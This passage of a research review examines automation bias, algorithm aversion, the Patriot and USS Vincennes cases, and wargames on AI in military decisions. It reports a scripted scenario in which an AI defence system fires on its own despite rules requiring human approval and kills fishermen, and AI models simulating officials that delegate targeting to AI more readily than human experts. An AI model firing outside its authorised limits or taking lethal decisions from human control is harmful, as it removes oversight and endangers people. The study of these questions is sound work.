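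|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No, it sold 76,230 | 0.08 |
| A North American country, the EU or an EU member imposes sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
| The United Kingdom triggers Article 50 to leave the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes, in March | 0.42 |

Copying the advice every time would have given an average score of 0.68, worse than the 0.50 from answering 50% every time. The advice came from a forecasting tournament and was probably worth following beforehand, but one of the three events surprised the forecasters, and anyone who started above 12% on that question scored worse by following the advice. The professionals' accuracy could have improved instead of falling if the sanctions had come in January or Tesla had sold 4,000 more cars. The loss was also only narrowly statistically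 significant (p = 0.042).

The professionals also discounted advice from human forecasters, so "algorithm aversion" is a misleading name for what they did. The Israeli participants preferred human intelligence officers to the system, which suggests doubts about machines that source data may relieve. The American professionals seemed reluctant to take advice from anyone, and an officer with that habit might discount a well-explained recommendation as much as an unexplained one.

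### What explanations changed for analysts

Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, tested AI explanations on experienced professionals and recorded whether their answers were right. Hood works at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, and wrote the study as a fellow at the National Intelligence University. Professionals were more accurate when the AI's recommendations were more explainable. They also said they relied more on these recommendations, but their behaviour showed no increase in reliance.

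The advice improved their work even though they did not take more of it, possibly because the explanations helped them choose which advice to take. In terms of the earlier inequality, an operator can reject more of the wrong recommendations (raising *h*) and fewer of the right ones (lowering *f*) and still accept the same number overall. If that happened, the explanations improved calibration, and an armed force that judged them by how many more recommendations its analysts accepted would have missed the benefit. The Israeli experiments could record only acceptances.

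Hood also let professionals choose how much explanation they saw. They became more accurate whichever level they chose, and disliked the AI less. The benefit may therefore have come from paying closer attention rather than from the amount of information, and task engagement did improve. This choice would be easy to add to a targeting interface, though an analyst with a long queue might pick the shortest explanation.

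People who called themselves experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Self-described non-experts were more likely to accept an AI's recommendation when its format changed each time, and their answers afterwards suggest they did so deliberately. Units usually have both newcomers and veterans, so the same interface could lead the newcomers to rely on the AI too much without affecting the veterans.

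### How overconfidence turns into rejection

The simplest explanation for why professionals ignore advice is that they overestimate their own judgment. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found that when national security officials gave a judgment a 90% chance of being right, it was right 58% of the time.

An official who makes that mistake will reject good advice while reasoning perfectly well. Because it makes sense to give way only to a more accurate adviser, an official who thinks she is right 90% of the time will overrule any system less accurate than that. If she is really right 58% of the time, she should have given way to every system above 58%. Take one that is right 80% of the time, and suppose that its errors are independent of hers. When the two disagree, the chance that the system is right is

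(0.8 × 0.42) / (0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.58) ≈ 0.74.

She overrules the machine whenever they disagree, and she is wrong about three times out of four. A colleague would not think her careless, because she looks at the evidence, forms a view and sticks to it.

The same holds for numerical estimates. If a person's errors have a typical size *s* and an adviser's have a typical size *r*, and the two are independent and unbiased, the best weight on the advice is

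*s*² / (*s*² + *r*²).

If a person and her adviser are equally good judges, she should give the advice a weight of 0.5. If she believes that her errors are half their true size, she will calculate a weight of 0.2 instead. Moderate overconfidence is therefore enough to explain why professionals move less than 30% of the way toward the advice.

In another experiment, Logg and colleagues found signs that overconfidence makes people less willing to rely on an algorithm. They asked 403 members of the public to estimate how American states ranked in airline passengers, after first choosing whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the choice was between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the choice was between the algorithm and themselves. Participants were equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, and the difference came from rating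 themselves above other people. Overconfidence therefore reduced their reliance on the algorithm, though most still chose it over their own estimate.

Overconfidence can explain only some of the evidence. Friedman's figure covers only judgments that officials rated at 90%, and none of those judgments were about targets on a screen. A radar operator who learns every day whether she was right may know her own accuracy much better. Overconfidence also cannot easily explain the Israeli result, because those participants were weighing one outside source against another and had no first answer of their own to defend. When the machine is wrong, overconfidence protects people, which could be part of the reason West Point cadets followed bad advice less often than civilians did.

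How much a stubborn operator costs depends on how good the machine is. For a machine with accuracy *p*, the formula for final accuracy in the aircraft task becomes

*a* + *s*(*p* − *a*),

where *a* is still the operator's own accuracy and *s* the share of contradictions in which the operator gives way.

For an operator who is right 77% of the time, as the cadets were in practice, this gives:

| Operator gives way in | Machine right 50% of the time | Machine right 95% of the time |
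|---|---|---|
| 20% of contradictions | 72% | 81% |
| 80% of contradictions | 55% | 91% |

The West Point and Australian experiments both used advice that was wrong about half the time. This matches the first column, where people who resist advice do better. Armed forces hope to buy more reliable systems, like those in the second column. With such systems, the same resistance would lower accuracy by ten points, and a commander who chose operators for how well they resisted bad advice in a laboratory could choose the wrong ones.

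## The case that the job matters more than the person

Whether a stubborn operator does good or harm depends on the machine, and operators do not choose their machines. They also do not choose how many other tasks they have, how long they get for each decision, where the key number appears on the screen, or what the rules require when they are unsure. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, argue that such conditions largely determine how people rely on machine advice. If so, an expert under pressure will make many of the same mistakes as a novice, and armed forces should put more effort into redesigning the work than into choosing or educating the people who do it.

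### Students in a simulated cockpit

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students that compared the same job with and without a machine's help. Each student flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred, pressed a button when a gauge strayed into its red zone, and signalled when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. For half the students, a monitoring aid announced these events and told them how to respond. The other half had to notice the events themselves.

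The researchers warned the aided students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others:

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Followed, of the six wrong instructions | 3.92 | Not applicable |
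| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The first row shows errors of omission. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, and students without it missed only 3%, so the events were easy to notice. (Skitka also gives the aided students' accuracy on these six events as 65%, but the averages imply 59%, and only 59% fits the totals.) Errors of commission were even more common. Students followed about two thirds of the wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by checking the gauge or map.

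If all mistakes count equally, the aid still helped overall. Its users gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If a mistake on one of those 12 were twice as serious as an ordinary one, the students would have been better off without the aid.

Participants in the nine-country aircraft survey often had a sensible reason to defer to the advice, even though it was wrong in half the rounds, because they could barely do the task themselves. Skitka's students did not have that reason, and they also underrated the aid. They estimated that it gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed its wrong instructions. Students who thought it erred more often tended to make fewer errors. The strongest link was with handing over responsibility, as students who agreed that the aid had let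 them off-load a task followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). But only 39 students answered these questions, and they did so after the flights, when some may have been trying to make sense of their own behaviour.

### Warnings, prompts and a second pair of eyes

If the job causes the errors, changing the job should reduce them. In a second experiment, Skitka's team tried several changes that an armed force could easily copy. They had 144 students use the same simulator, half of the crews with one person and half with two. They told some students that they could check the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and taught a third group about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

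Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Only explaining the errors helped. Students who had heard the explanation still followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those told they must check and 3.84 for those told they could. The explanation did not reduce the number of events they missed. One likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives a person something to check, while catching an unannounced event requires watching the gauges when nothing seems to be happening.

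The second person's failure to help is more surprising. If two people each miss 31% of unannounced events independently, both should miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. The experiment found no significant difference between one-person and two-person crews, though it was large enough to detect an improvement of that size, with a margin of error on the difference of about 0.7 events. The partners were probably not independent, because they watched the same screen and used the same aid. The second student also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which represented a co-pilot's other duties. This extra work makes the result harder to interpret, but it also makes the test more like a headquarters, where the lawyer or commander who reviews a target has other work too.

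These results complicate the view that the job matters more than the person. Having an aid made a large difference to what students noticed, but the researchers detected no effect from an on-screen prompt or a second crew member. Teaching people about the problem worked better than either.

### Pilots and a fire that was not there

These errors might be specific to students. So Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots who flew glass-cockpit aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights during which the automation failed to do something or gave false information.

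The clearest result came from a false warning of an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, even though researchers had reminded them of five other signs that would accompany a real fire, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Students had followed about two thirds of the aid's wrong instructions, so at first glance the professionals did worse.

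The comparison reflects less badly on the pilots than it seems to. Their figure comes from one type of emergency, in which one mistake is far worse than the other, whereas the students risked nothing by pressing the wrong button. An airliner can usually fly on after its crew shuts down a healthy engine, but a real fire may destroy the aircraft if the crew ignores it. If a pilot thinks missing a real fire is 20 times as bad as responding to a false alarm, shutting down the engine is the better choice whenever the chance of a real fire is above about 5%.

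It counts against the pilots that they could have looked for the other signs first and that they misremembered the event. Mosier and colleagues report that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who recalls seeing confirming evidence will not learn from the mistake, and an investigator who relies on the pilot's account will think the check took place.

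Pilots doing the same job also differed from one another in a way that favours the person over the job. Mosier and colleagues told some of them they would have to account for their performance, which made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern after the experiment, so it could mean that careful people feel responsible, rather than that feeling responsible makes people careful.

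A parallel experiment at NASA used pilots in crews of two, and Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem. The experiment did not test pilots working alone, so it cannot show whether the second pilot helped.

### Why people stop watching a reliable machine

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave the most influential explanation of these results in a 2010 review. They argued that automation bias and complacency, which means checking a machine too rarely, both result from how people divide their attention. An operator with several tasks takes attention away from whatever seems to be going well. The machine is usually right, so nothing bad happens, and the operator gives it even less attention next time. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both problems affect experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that practice and instructions do not prevent them.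 The claim about instructions is a little too strong for Skitka's results, since explaining the errors reduced errors of commission, though most remained.

A simple sum shows why complacency need not be stupid. Let *p* be the machine's accuracy, *L* the loss from letting an error through and *c* the cost of a check, mostly attention that the operator could have given to something else. If a check always finds the error, it is worth making only when

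(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

Checking a recommendation is worthwhile when the burden of checking is smaller than the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. At 90% accuracy, that burden must be less than a tenth of the harm, and at 99.9%, less than a thousandth. An operator who follows this rule will check less as the machine improves, and eventually will rarely be checking when it fails. Suppose the operator catches 80% of errors when the machine is 90% accurate, but only 10% when it is 99% accurate. Then 2 errors per 100 recommendations get through with the less accurate machine, and 0.9 with the more accurate one. The more accurate machine is still safer overall, but the operator contributes almost nothing to that safety, catching one error in every 1,000 recommendations.

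Operators seldom know *p* and have to infer it from experience. This may help explain why people make more errors with automation whose accuracy is consistent than with automation whose accuracy varies, as David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported in a 2017 review. Under Laplace's rule, a standard one for learning from experience, the estimated chance of failure after *n* successes in a row is 1/(*n* + 2), which is 10% after eight good recommendations and 0.1% after 998. When a machine's accuracy varies, its operator is regularly reminded that it can fail. In Tao's imaginary nuclear crises, people who had seen the AI make one glaring mistake were also much less willing to follow its recommendation to strike.

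If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, the West Point cadets would become less resistant to bad advice after months with a system that was nearly always right, whatever their education. Nobody has tested this on the cadets.

### Time pressure and the choice of errors

Military work adds time pressure. Mary Cummings argued in 2004 that decision-support systems for time-critical work encourage automation bias, because people given a computer's solution may not look for evidence against it. She advised against high levels of automation in settings such as military command and air traffic control, where conditions change quickly and no aid is perfectly reliable. Her advice poses a dilemma for armed forces, because they most want automation when they have little time to check it.

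Designers also influence which errors people make. A system that detects missile launchers has a threshold for how strong the evidence must be before it gives an alert, and lowering that threshold produces more false alarms but fewer misses. In *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) used a simulated task in which people had to keep drones from colliding. They note that earlier research had found that false alarms and misses have unequal effects on how readily people act on an alert and how readily they stay passive when there is none. It was unclear whether this was because some failures are easier to notice or because they do more damage to trust.

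If operators ignore alerts because most are false, a course on automation bias would address the wrong problem. The remedy might be to change the alert threshold.

### One kind of weapon, two sets of rules

The US Army and Navy provide a comparison outside the laboratory. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for the research centre CSET, examined the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and can guide missiles to intercept them, and both offer a similar range of settings:

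| What the software does | Aegis setting | Patriot setting | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays tracks | Manual identification | Manual identification | Identifies each track and decides whether to fire |
| Labels tracks as friend, unknown or hostile | Identification doctrines | Automatic identification | Decides whether to fire |
| Picks out threats | Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement | Fires |
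| Fires at threats that meet set conditions | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement | Can stop it |

The services used these settings differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, partly because ballistic missiles leave very little time to decide. Critics said the Army's training emphasised rote drills over judgment. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track, even when the software could do it, and its manuals warned them that parts of the system could fail.

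During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The system had misclassified both aircraft. In a third friendly-fire incident, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system. In some of the incidents Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode, and a person approved the engagement, as the rules required, without preventing the mistake.

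In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and blamed a chain of human and machine failures, including the way the Army operated the system and its protocols, displays and software. The board thought all of these were poorly suited to the mission. Kahn and colleagues also cite the confidence left over from Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War. They quote a researcher who described the operators' attitude as "an unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation".

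This is good evidence that operators can be present, qualified and formally in control while contributing little. It is weaker evidence that Army procedure was the cause, because the two services also differ in their people, their usual targets and how much warning they can expect. To show how much of the bias came from the default setting, researchers would have to change that setting for comparable crews.

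### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The Navy's preference for human judgment did not prevent a worse disaster. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) combined the crew's testimony with the ship's data recordings, which allows a fairly detailed reconstruction.

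The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used, 27 minutes behind schedule. The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats, with one of its guns out of action. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the ship's first detection of the aircraft and the captain's decision to fire. The main steps were these:

1. Under standing guidance, crews labelled every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The airliner therefore began with a hostile label that somebody would have to remove.
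2. An operator queried the aircraft's transponder, a device that answers radio queries with a code. His equipment picked up a code in Mode II, a military mode, that the ship associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was not transmitting in Mode II. The likely source was a military aircraft on the ground, because the equipment kept listening to the area around the airfield until somebody moved its range setting by hand.
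3. The operator announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label into the system. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft.
4. A sailor checked the flight schedule and found no matching flight. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, he was working in a darkened room, the airliner was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.
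5. When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending. His own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed the report on without looking at the altitude on the console in front of him.
6. Some 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, the captain gave the order to fire. The aircraft was above 13,000 feet and still climbing.

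Much of this supports the view that the job matters. The captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time, so he depended on what people told him. He had moved his best air defence officer to the seat beside him, which left a less experienced officer in that officer's usual position and removed a check. The crew had recently trained to pick out 17 attacking aircraft from ordinary traffic near the Philippines, but in that exercise they told friend from enemy mainly by a military identification signal, which an airliner does not send.

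The base rates should have made the crew cautious. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, while Iranian F-14s had flown about one patrol a day from there during the previous week. But the task force's ships had issued 150 challenges to aircraft in the month before the shootdown, only two of them to commercial flights. A sailor who had learned from those challenges would have expected a suspicious aircraft to be military.

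### Did the crew reject a correct identification?

Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes as a case of harmful bias against automation. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but that the crew did not seem to recognise this. If so, it would be a lethal example of algorithm aversion among professionals.

The official inquiry supports only half of that account. The ship's sensors recorded the climb correctly, but Aegis never identified the plane as an airliner, so the crew had no such identification to reject. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". People had to make that judgment. The system first labeled the plane "unidentified assumed hostile", and a person changed the label to F-14. Aegis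 did pick up the airliner's Mode III transponder code, which fitted a civilian aircraft, but Iranian military aircraft also used that mode.

The air defence officer trusted a colleague's spoken report of the altitude and did not check the screen. No one considered the altitude on the screen and rejected it. He later said of his colleagues, "I had no reason to doubt them." His mistake resembles automation bias, except that he trusted a person instead of a machine. The first mistake, over the transponder, was closer to ordinary automation bias, since the operator read a real signal correctly but attached it to the wrong aircraft. Teaching crews to trust Aegis more would not have addressed either mistake.

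The petty officer's report is the hardest part to explain. The Navy sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress reject information that does not fit the situation they believe they are in. Three other crew members backed the report of a descent, though the inquiry could not establish that they had reached that view independently. Like the pilots who remembered signs of a fire, they recalled evidence that the recordings contradict. Their version also reached the public because Crowe initially announced that the plane was diving, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* shows.

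The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much these errors mattered and whom to blame. General George Crist of Central Command thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal, and faulted the air defence officer for not looking at his console. Crowe doubted that the altitude alone would have settled the matter. He thought the crew would probably have done the same thing without the F-14 label, because the unidentified aircraft was closing on a ship in battle and had not answered warnings. He recommended dropping the censure of an officer that Crist had reported, and the Secretary of Defense agreed. The military was judging its own people and had an interest in finding nobody culpable. The altitude recordings are better evidence, because they contradicted the Navy's first account.

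The changes that followed addressed both the job and the person. Crist ordered a correction to the guidance that labelled every track from Iran as an assumed enemy. The Pentagon planned to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Yet a procedure that favours human judgment over the machine can also favour firing. A 1991 Navy training manual still told crews with little time and no correct transponder reply that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

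### Accidents are a biased sample

An obvious objection is that researchers study both cases because they went wrong. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control centre in one week in July 1988, and warships in the Gulf let almost all such traffic pass. Patriot crews used the same procedures in other engagements, which nobody has investigated because the crews hit the right targets.

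Accident files alone can't show that poor checking causes accidents, however many accidents they cover, because they leave out the cases in which crews checked and avoided one. Suppose that Patriot crews approve 95% of the machine's recommendations without checking, and that the few crews who do check never find an error. Investigators would then find unchecked approval in about 95% of accidents, although checking would have prevented none of them. Comparisons between the services have the same gap. Three deaths under the Army's rules and 290 under the Navy's don't show which rules are safer without a count of the aircraft that each service tracked and correctly left alone.

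The experiments do not have this defect, because every aided student faced the same planted failures whether or not the flight went well. This is the main reason to believe that automation causes some of the errors rather than merely accompanying them. The two accidents still refute the claim that trained people with a duty to decide will always notice when something is wrong, but they cannot show how often such people fail.

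Near misses would give a fairer sample, and the Vincennes inquiry describes one. On 8 June 1988, less than four weeks before the shootdown, USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The flight turned as the ship directed and nearly hit another airliner. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested and the American embassy apologised. The ship's crew had mistakenly treated an airliner as a possible threat. It was the first documented conflict between a civilian flight and one of the task force's ships.

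## Whether choices made alone hold up in teams: wargames and exercises

On the Vincennes, errors passed from one crew member to the next, but most experiments on machine advice tested people alone at a screen, with no opponent reacting to their choices. If colleagues correct one another, these experiments exaggerate how much bad advice would get through a headquarters. But if colleagues repeat one another's errors, requiring a second or third person to approve a strike may add little protection. Wargames, exercises and operations come closer to a real command setting, but the people who run them have mostly counted things other than errors.

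### What a game adds, and what it costs

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2021), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, define a wargame as having human players, an immersive scenario, rules, and outcomes that depend on what the players do. A player who approves a strike may first have to persuade teammates who disagree, and may then lose an ally or face retaliation in the next round, whereas a survey respondent just goes on to the next question. According to Tecott (2022), whose *Article Review 157* assesses their article, supporters of wargaming therefore expect behaviour in a game to be closer than survey answers to behaviour in a real crisis.

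Team games need a lot of people. Suppose a researcher has 240 officers and wants to know whether a warning label changes how often they approve a strike. If the officers answer alone, they give 240 answers, and the margin of error on the difference between the versions with and without the label is about 13 percentage points either way. Teams of six would give only 40 answers, which raises the margin to about 31 points.

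Researchers also have less control over a game. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, object that most games run only once. If a game with an AI adviser ends in war, nobody can tell whether the adviser caused it or the players would have gone to war anyway. They also worry that umpires, who decide what happens between rounds, can steer a game towards the result its sponsor wants. They propose running the same game many times and changing one condition at random. A critic in Military Strategy Magazine rejects this approach, arguing that games are not real and that nobody should use numbers from them to infer trends.

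Even a repeated game involves compromises. In *Wargames as Data*, Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) describe three conflicting aims: a clear answer to the research question, realism, and players who care about the outcome. Designers often invent countries, for example, so that players will think about the problem instead of acting out what they believe Beijing would do. But in one of their own games, which used an imaginary map, players treated the large country at the top as Russia. Designers can also script the opponent so that every team faces the same events, but then a team's actions in the first round don't affect the second.

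Players also know that they are in a game, and Tecott doubts that any designer can reproduce the stress of a decision that could destroy cities. Players in a game about a new AI weapon probably expect the weapon to go wrong, whereas an analyst halfway through a night shift does not. Such games may therefore make people look more watchful than they are on duty.

### One question, a survey and 425 games

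The most direct comparison between a survey and a game is about nuclear weapons, not AI. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, asked whether countries that own smaller, more precise nuclear weapons are more likely to use nuclear weapons at all. They studied this with 208 survey respondents and the players of 425 online games.

In the game, SIGNAL, three players each run an imaginary country on a map of hexagons. Over five rounds they compete to build towns and bases, collect resources and hold territory. Two of the countries have nuclear weapons. In 209 games, they had only high-yield weapons, each of which destroys six hexagons. In the other 216 games, they also had a low-yield weapon that destroys one hexagon and a weapon that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disable whatever is on one hexagon. Players could threaten and bluff, and some made alliances and broke them.

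Survey respondents advised the leader of an imaginary state in three situations like those in the game: a rival's plan for a nearby military base, a cyber attack of unknown origin and a nuclear threat. They could recommend as many responses as they liked. Reddie and Goldblum report regression coefficients, which imply these percentages:

| | High-yield weapons only | Smaller weapons as well |
|---|---|---|
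| Survey: recommended nuclear use | 33% | 64% |
| Games: somebody used a nuclear weapon | 73% | 73% |
| Games, without the final round | 61% | 66% |
| Survey: recommended high-yield use | 33% | 20% |
| Games: somebody used a high-yield weapon | 71% | 69% |

(The article's text gives a smaller coefficient for the first row than its table does, but only the table's value fits the other statistics.)

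Adding the smaller weapons nearly doubled the share of survey respondents who recommended nuclear use, but it made no visible difference in the games. The gap between the two results is about three and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Reddie and Goldblum also tried leaving out the final round, in which players could fire without fear of retaliation. That brought the games slightly closer to the survey, but the five-point rise could easily be due to chance.

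Consequences may explain part of the gap, since a player who fires a nuclear weapon risks one in return, while a respondent who recommends it loses nothing. The rankings fit this explanation, because respondents were more willing to include a small nuclear weapon among their recommendations than to rank it first. Only about 9% of those with just high-yield weapons, and 15% of those who also had smaller ones, ranked nuclear use first, and a difference that small could be chance.

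The number of options may explain more of the difference. Respondents offered the smaller weapons apparently had three nuclear options instead of one. If each person had a one-in-three chance of ticking each option, independently of the others, about 70% would tick at least one, even if the smaller weapons made nobody more willing to use nuclear weapons. The actual pattern was less simple, since fewer respondents chose the high-yield weapon when they had alternatives.

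Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta (2023) offer another explanation in *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories*. When two equal rivals both have nuclear weapons, having them at all may matter more than which kind they have. Their preliminary analysis also suggests that, in games with conflict, players who had the smaller weapons escalated faster, which a count of the games that went nuclear would not show. But the survey and the games differed in so many ways that nobody can say which difference mattered most.

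Surveys and games can also agree. Lin-Greenberg ran crisis games with national security professionals in which an adversary shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Players were more restrained after losing a drone, and a survey experiment supported the result. His treatment changed only what had happened, whereas the smaller weapons in SIGNAL changed what people could do. Survey respondents can imagine losing a crew without facing an opponent. If that is why his two methods agreed, surveys about AI should be most reliable on how people judge an event, such as a strike that killed civilians, and less reliable on which tools people would use against an enemy who can respond.

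### Who has to be at the table

SIGNAL's players included people from a university laboratory and an online marketplace for small jobs. In 2019 *Science* published *Applying wargames to real-world policies*, a letter by Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues about this kind of research, with a reply from Reddie's team. Reddie and Goldblum cite the letter as an example of doubts about using people outside the policy elite to study national security. PolicyEd, an educational site of Stanford's Hoover Institution, also lists having players with the right expertise and demographics as one mark of a good analytic game.

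The objection is reasonable, because a senior officer knows what a staff can do in an hour and what its lawyers will refuse. Reddie himself later argued, in an April 2026 War on the Rocks article with Panda, that players bring institutional knowledge and professional beliefs that interviews may never reveal. People recruited from an online marketplace bring different knowledge and beliefs.

Reddie and Goldblum defend their sample by citing Kertzer's finding that elites and the public usually respond alike. They also report that players used nuclear weapons about as often in games with more college graduates, self-described nuclear experts or people with national security jobs as in other games.

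Reddie and Goldblum's own evidence is weaker than it looks. Their analysis of whole games includes the traits of all three players, even the one who had no nuclear weapons to use. A second analysis is meant to examine individual players, but its main estimates are identical to those for whole games, and its standard errors are smaller by exactly the amount that counting every game twice would produce. Reddie and Goldblum seem to have assigned the game's result to both nuclear-armed players, so a player who never used nuclear weapons would count as having used them if the opponent did.

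Only their analysis of who fired first appears to link people to their own choices. Women had 28% lower odds of firing first than men. Players with national security experience had an estimated 6% higher odds than others, but the plausible range, from 30% lower to 62% higher, is too wide to show whether experience matters. In the survey, age and politics made a clear difference. The odds of recommending nuclear use were about a third as high for respondents aged 30 or older as for younger ones. This contrast could mean that competition weakens the influence of personal traits, or only that the analysis of the games could not detect it.

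A more practical answer is to vary the players as well as the rules. Reinhardt and colleagues describe three versions of SIGNAL: a tabletop game for elites, a board game for experts and other knowledgeable players, and an online game for anyone. Researchers could identify an effect in many online games with the public, then run a few games with officials to test whether it holds for them too.

How much it matters who plays a wargame depends on the question. A game with strangers can show whether talking a recommendation over makes a group more likely to accept it. But noticing that a supposed missile launcher is a water truck takes practice that strangers have not had, so their game cannot show whether a targeting team would catch the mistake.

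### An AI weapon misfires near Taiwan

SIGNAL does not include AI. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) studies the main game that does, and covers 214 players from universities, intelligence agencies, the armed forces and government, in 48 teams. *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas) places the sessions between August 2023 and November 2024.

Each team played deputy cabinet officials advising the US president. Chinese militia boats are crowding an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near Taiwan, and the crews are overworked. The commander asks to switch on a new AI defence system that chooses targets and can either fire by itself or wait for a person. The researchers varied two facts about it at random:

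| Feature | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at assessing threats in tests | 70–85% | 95–99% |
| Crew training | Basic, mostly on computers | Extensive, including very similar conditions |

Teams then chose rules for opening fire. In the second round, they learned that the system had fired on militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. Some teams read that China was now asserting control over Taiwan's seas and airspace, while the others read that China was angry but calling for calm.

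Lamparth and colleagues found that China's behaviour changed what teams recommended, but they found no effect from the system's accuracy or the crew's training. Taken at face value, this is alarming, because the experts gave much the same orders with both systems even though, at the middle of each accuracy range, the less accurate one is wrong about 22% of the time and the more accurate one 3%. By contrast, individual officers in Lushenko's survey, like the public, clearly trusted the most precise systems more.

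But the game could have missed a large effect. With 24 teams on each side, the margin of error on a difference is about 28 points either way, and the researchers had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was truly about 40 points or more. Lamparth and colleagues had noted a statistically non-significant tendency towards an effect of accuracy in an earlier version with 21 teams, but the larger sample did not confirm it.

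Teams may also have ignored accuracy because they had already decided to leave the firing to a person. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing one of China's military leaders in a similar Hoover game in autumn 2025. His team learned that the system had reached 95% accuracy in tests. Every group still required a person to give the final order to fire, and kept that rule as the crisis worsened. If most of the 48 teams felt the same way, a higher test score could have had little effect on their orders.

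A preference for human control fits the views of Lushenko's officers, who trusted fully autonomous systems least, but it does not show that human control would help. Keating's team insisted on human approval, but the script had the system malfunction and fire anyway. In the 214-expert game, the president also switched on the weapon regardless of the team's advice. Giving every team the same accident made the second round comparable, but the researchers could not learn whether a person in the loop would have prevented it. Players decided how much authority to delegate, but never had to judge whether a particular boat that the system had called hostile really was.

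*Human vs. Machine* also does not show whether players' backgrounds predicted their choices. The researchers asked the human players about their expertise, age, gender and education, but their published analysis of background covers players simulated by AI models. Teams' earlier choices are a better guide to their later ones. Of the human teams that took aggressive action in the first round, 94% did so again in the second, compared with 65% of those that had taken de-escalatory action. This suggests that teams differed in lasting ways, but it does not explain why. The categories are also crude, since the researchers classed leaving both targeting and firing to humans as aggressive.

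Simulated players would solve the shortage of experts if they behaved like human ones. Lamparth and colleagues gave the same scenario to three OpenAI models, now several generations old, and told each to act out a whole team's discussion. The models agreed with the humans on many actions, but their simulated officials rarely argued. Describing all the officials as strict pacifists or all as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices. The two newer models were also more likely than the human experts to let the AI pick targets while a person fired.

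More recent models may behave differently. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected AI players to escalate a border crisis but at first found that they avoided war. Simulated teams cannot replace studies of officers, because nobody knows in advance where the teams' behavior will differ from the officers'.

### Whether groups correct their members

In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), Kertzer and three colleagues used three large experiments to test whether groups make the errors that their members make alone. They examined three tendencies that make people more warlike: reading an opponent's act as deliberate when it may have been an accident, thinking less of a proposal because the opponent made it, and gambling to avoid a loss.

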